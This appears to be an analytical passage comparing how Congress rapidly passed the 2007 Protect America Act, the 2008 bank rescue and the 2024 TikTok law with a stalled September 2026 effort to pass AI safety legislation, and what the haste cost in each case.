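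The Take It Down Act is only partly encouraging for supporters of frontier safety rules. It passed by the same fast procedures that John Kennedy and Warner tried to use or would have needed in September 2026. But its sponsors had a committee's approval before they asked for unanimous consent, and they could show members who had been harmed. Even with the president's support and almost no opposition in Congress, the bill took 11 months to get from its first introduction to his signature.

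## Laws that Congress passed in days or weeks

Congress can pass a disputed law quickly, even close to an election. In August 2007, it loosened the rules for foreign surveillance four days after senators introduced the bill. In autumn 2008, it gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system, two weeks after the Treasury asked and a month before a presidential election. In 2024, the House took eight days to pass a bill forcing the sale of TikTok, and the Senate took six more weeks. In all three cases the president wanted a law, which was not true of the AI effort of September 2026. All three laws also had problems that a slower process might have caught.

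### The Protect America Act, August 2007

A 1978 law required intelligence agencies to get an order from a special court before intercepting many communications inside the United States. By 2007, messages between two foreigners often passed through American equipment, so agencies sometimes needed an order to spy on a foreigner abroad. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that this left a dangerous gap.

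Senators Mitch McConnell and Kit Bond, both Republicans, introduced the Protect America Act on Wednesday 1 August 2007. The Senate passed it on Friday and the House on Saturday, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007*. President George W. Bush signed it on Sunday.

Democrats controlled both chambers, and most of them opposed the bill. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid preferred a version with earlier court review, but he got unanimous consent for an hour of debate, no amendments, and a vote on each version. Each needed 60 votes to pass. The Republican bill got 60, with 28 against, according to ProPublica, while the Democratic version fell short.

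Any opponent could have refused Reid's request and forced the Senate through cloture during its August recess. None did, probably because nobody wanted the blame if terrorists attacked while the gap was still open. The intelligence director had also briefed close to 40 senators in a secure room a week or so earlier. On the night of the vote he sat just outside the chamber, and Bond invited colleagues to go and ask him which bill he supported, according to the debate on GovInfo. (The sponsor of the Democratic version had just told the Senate that the director supported that one.)

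House Democrats brought up their own bill on Friday night under suspension of the rules, but it didn't get the two-thirds vote it needed. The next day their majority leader, Steny Hoyer, got unanimous consent to bring up the Senate's bill, according to GovInfo. It passed 227 to 183, with 41 Democrats in favor.

The bill also moved fast because the subject was not new. In a letter to Senate leaders the day after Bush signed the bill, the Director of National Intelligence (2007) wrote that discussion of the problem went back to 2006. The law would also last only 180 days. Senator Joe Lieberman, who voted for it, told colleagues they would have six months to find something better.

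### The financial rescue, September and October 2008

On 19 September 2008, after several large financial companies had failed, the Treasury asked for power to buy $700 billion of mortgage-related assets that banks could no longer sell. Its draft, which circulated the next day, was three pages long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*. The draft would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

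Congress rewrote the draft in nine days. Members added limits on executive pay, a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and required the money to be released in stages. Congress could vote under fast-track rules to block the last $350 billion. Some AI stop-order rules could use similar guaranteed votes.

Bush and the leaders of both parties asked the House to pass the bailout bill, but the House rejected it 228 to 205 on 29 September. MPR News' *House rejects bailout plan* (2008) reported that too few members would support an unpopular measure five weeks before an election. The Dow Jones share index fell 777.68 points that day, its largest one-day point loss until then, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008).

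The Senate then put the rescue into a House bill on insurance coverage for mental illness, because the Constitution requires tax measures to start in the House. Senators also raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000, extended many expiring tax breaks, and added a new one for makers of children's wooden arrows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* (2009), the Senate passed the package 74 to 25 on 1 October, and the House accepted it unchanged two days later, 263 to 171. Bush signed it that afternoon.

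House Republicans still voted against the bill, 108 to 91, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*. Democrats supplied 172 of the 263 votes for a Republican president's request. It's hard to know why the bill picked up 58 votes, because the market fell, the Senate acted and popular provisions were added, all within four days. Members who said they had changed their minds because of the economy also had good reason not to mention the tax breaks.

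### The TikTok law, March and April 2024

The House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive in March 2023. Members of both parties then spent most of a year on a bill, which they introduced on 5 March 2024. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, about six months to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and internet hosting.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a classified hearing on the TikTok bill on 7 March 2024 and approved it later that day, according to its *TikTok on the Clock* (2024). The vote was 50 to 0 (Han and Ji, 2024). Speaker Mike Johnson and the White House supported the bill, and the House passed it under suspension of the rules on 13 March by 352 to 65.

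Secret evidence seems to have mattered less to the TikTok bill than this timetable suggests. The classified hearing may have firmed up support, but it can't explain most of it, because the bill already had 20 cosponsors on the day it was introduced. Officials also briefed the full House the day before the vote, and several members walked out unconvinced, saying they had heard nothing specific to TikTok, according to Axios' *House passes bill that could lead to TikTok ban* (2024).

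The Senate had no matching bill, and its leaders did not hurry. In April, Johnson attached the TikTok bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that President Joe Biden badly wanted. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had asked for a longer deadline, and the new text gave ByteDance 270 days, with a possible 90 more. The House passed that part of the package 360 to 58 on 20 April, the Senate passed the whole package 79 to 18 on 23 April, and Biden signed it the next day. The bill is known for its speed, but it took 50 days from introduction to law and would probably have taken longer without the aid package.

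### How September 2026 compares

| Condition | Surveillance, 2007 | Bank rescue, 2008 | TikTok, 2024 | AI safety, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's request or support | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; Trump called the danger a hoax |
| Agreement among leaders of both chambers | To hold a vote, but not on the bill | Yes | House in March, Senate in April | No |
| Visible deadline or loss | Recess, with a reported intelligence gap | Falling markets and failing banks | None of its own; the aid was urgent | An election and computer break-ins, but little visible harm |
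| Text ready to vote on | Yes | After nine days of rewriting | Yes, after most of a year | Several texts, none with enough support |
| Vehicle | Not needed | An unrelated House bill | The foreign aid package | None secured |
| Sunset or narrow scope | 180 days | Two years at most for new purchases | Mainly one company; no sunset | Kennedy's bill was narrow, Warner's was not |

The AI effort came closest to matching these laws in having a text ready. John Kennedy's kill switch bill was short enough to vote on, and the House had two detailed bills with sponsors from both parties. But the surveillance and TikTok bills reached the floor after months of work with the officials who wanted them. In 2008, the Treasury and congressional leaders bargained over one draft because they had already agreed that there would be a law. In 2026, each group of sponsors had its own text, and no leader was making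 them choose one.

A recess can push members to finish a bill or let them leave without one, depending on whom voters would blame. In 2007, the administration had said publicly that terrorists might exploit the gap, so leaving without a bill looked dangerous. In September 2026, the president was telling voters there was no danger, so members who went home could cite him.

Voters could also connect some losses with Congress more easily than others. The share index fell on the day of the 2008 vote, and millions of people had retirement savings in the market. Nothing comparable happened when the House left town in September 2026, and the loss that Jacob Coxon warned about was still in the future.

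The TikTok bill is the closest match on procedure, because Johnson was Speaker both times. In 2024 he moved it from introduction to House passage in eight days, using the same suspension procedure that was available to him on 14 September 2026. That strengthens the case that the calendar was not his main reason for refusing an AI vote. The politics were much easier in 2024, though, because the bill mostly affected one Chinese-owned company, while most AI safety bills would regulate some of the largest American ones.

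### What speed cost

The Protect America Act required the special court to review the government's procedures, but the court had up to 180 days to rule and the law expired after 180 days, so the safeguard could hardly work. Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, pointed this out during the debate, but the agreement to vote that night allowed no amendments.

Feingold also objected that the bill covered surveillance directed at anyone abroad, including American soldiers and journalists, when the agreed problem was foreigners talking to foreigners. The sunset limited this less than it seemed to, because the government could authorize surveillance for up to a year at a time, and existing authorizations stayed in force after the law expired.

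Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked for a replacement on the night the House passed the bill. In a letter to two committee chairs, she called many of the bill's provisions "unacceptable" (Office of Speaker Pelosi, *Pelosi Requests Conyers and Reyes Offer Legislation to Amend FISA*, 2007). The administration had refused to give the committees all the documents they wanted, and on 16 August she and Reid were still asking for them. Congress had therefore given up its best leverage by voting before it had the information.

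The sunset did bring Congress back to the subject, but late, and it gave both critics and the administration a second chance to change the law. Members extended it by 15 days, the House rejected a further 21-day extension, and the law lapsed in February 2008. The replacement enacted that July required court orders for targeting Americans abroad. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over earlier wiretapping, which Bush had wanted and many Democrats had opposed.

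The 2008 rescue had a different fault. Congress voted for a plan to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks, on 14 October, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead. By late January 2009 it had spent or committed about $350 billion, none of it through the asset auctions that members had debated.

The final text of the 2008 law that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument if it judged that necessary for stability. The government used that wording to rescue carmakers in December 2008, after the Senate had blocked a separate bill to do so. The U.S. Treasury's *TARP Programs* puts the commitment to the car industry at about $82 billion. Many members of Congress felt misled, and in 2010 Congress cut the program's limit to $475 billion.

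Still, the loose wording may have saved the program. Buying bank shares was faster than pricing thousands of complicated securities, and a tighter law would have forced the Treasury to return to Congress during a panic. The government paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2024), far less than voters had feared. Members writing an AI law in two weeks would face a similar choice. If they don't know which test or safeguard will work, they can give a regulator wide discretion, but then they have to trust whoever holds the office.

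The TikTok law survived a Supreme Court challenge in January 2025, but the government did not enforce it. The ban took effect on 19 January, and Donald Trump suspended enforcement the next day, when he took office. He extended the suspension three times that year, then signed a fifth order in September that approved a sale and gave the parties another 120 days to complete it. Lawfare called the orders an attempt to "legalize by fiat" what Congress had prohibited, because they also told companies that they were not breaking the law.

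Cantwell's extension may have contributed to this. Under the House's original deadline of about six months, the ban would have begun in October 2024, while Biden was still president. The extension to 270 days moved the start to the day before Trump's inauguration. This helped the bill pass the Senate, but it also left enforcement to Trump, who didn't want to enforce the ban. ByteDance might have won a delay in court even under the original deadline.

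The new owners announced their joint venture in January 2026, a year after the ban began. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. The law also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on operating the recommendation algorithm. The venture licenses a copy of that algorithm from ByteDance. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that some members of Congress question whether Chinese influence has ended. Trump maintains, in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, that American partners will retrain and monitor the algorithm.

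Members who disagree can do little about it. The law gives the Attorney General sole authority to enforce it, and the September order directed the department to resist any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it themselves. Haste was probably not the main cause, since a slower bill could easily have had the same clause. But an AI safety duty that only a cabinet secretary can enforce may likewise have little effect under a president who opposes it, even if Congress passes it over a veto.

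### Why three examples are too few

This section includes these three laws because they passed quickly, so comparing them can't show how often the same conditions end in failure. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 had the president's support, a dramatic briefing and a finished text, but fell short of 60 votes. The rescue bill also failed at first, on 29 September 2008, even though almost every condition in the table was already in place.

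A more recent failure involved the Protect America Act's 2008 replacement, which created Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual court orders. Congress has to renew this power periodically, and in April 2026 Trump demanded an 18-month renewal a few days before it was due to expire. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the House voted down both that renewal and a five-year version, and that Congress extended the power only to the end of the month.

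In June the House failed to pass another short extension of the FISA 702 surveillance authority as members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The authority lapsed on 12 June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass. A presidential request and a fixed deadline had moved a Congress run by the other party in 2007, but they were not enough this time. Adding a sunset to an AI law to win votes carries the same risk, because a future Congress may let the law lapse without deciding to repeal it.

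With six conditions and three cases, several explanations fit equally well. The conditions also affect one another. A president who asks for a law usually sends a draft, which gives leaders something to agree on and members a reason to fear delay. Some of the table's entries are generous. TikTok had no deadline of its own, and whether someone counts the foreign aid as one could depend on whether they want deadlines to matter.

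The conclusions also depend on which laws are chosen as examples. Solender, writing during the September alarm, argued that the parties cooperate most often in crises, and cited the 2022 gun safety law. Biden signed it 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. A small group of senators from both parties wrote the text, much as Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were trying to do in 2026. Congress had no fixed deadline and was responding to the deaths more than to any date.

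The cases are better evidence of what a law doesn't need in order to pass quickly. It can pass without a sunset clause, without being attached to a larger bill, and even when the leaders who schedule the vote dislike it. A major law can also pass a month before an election.

Congress did not quickly pass a law the president opposed in any of the three cases. Three cases are too few to show that it never happens, but it is unlikely because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
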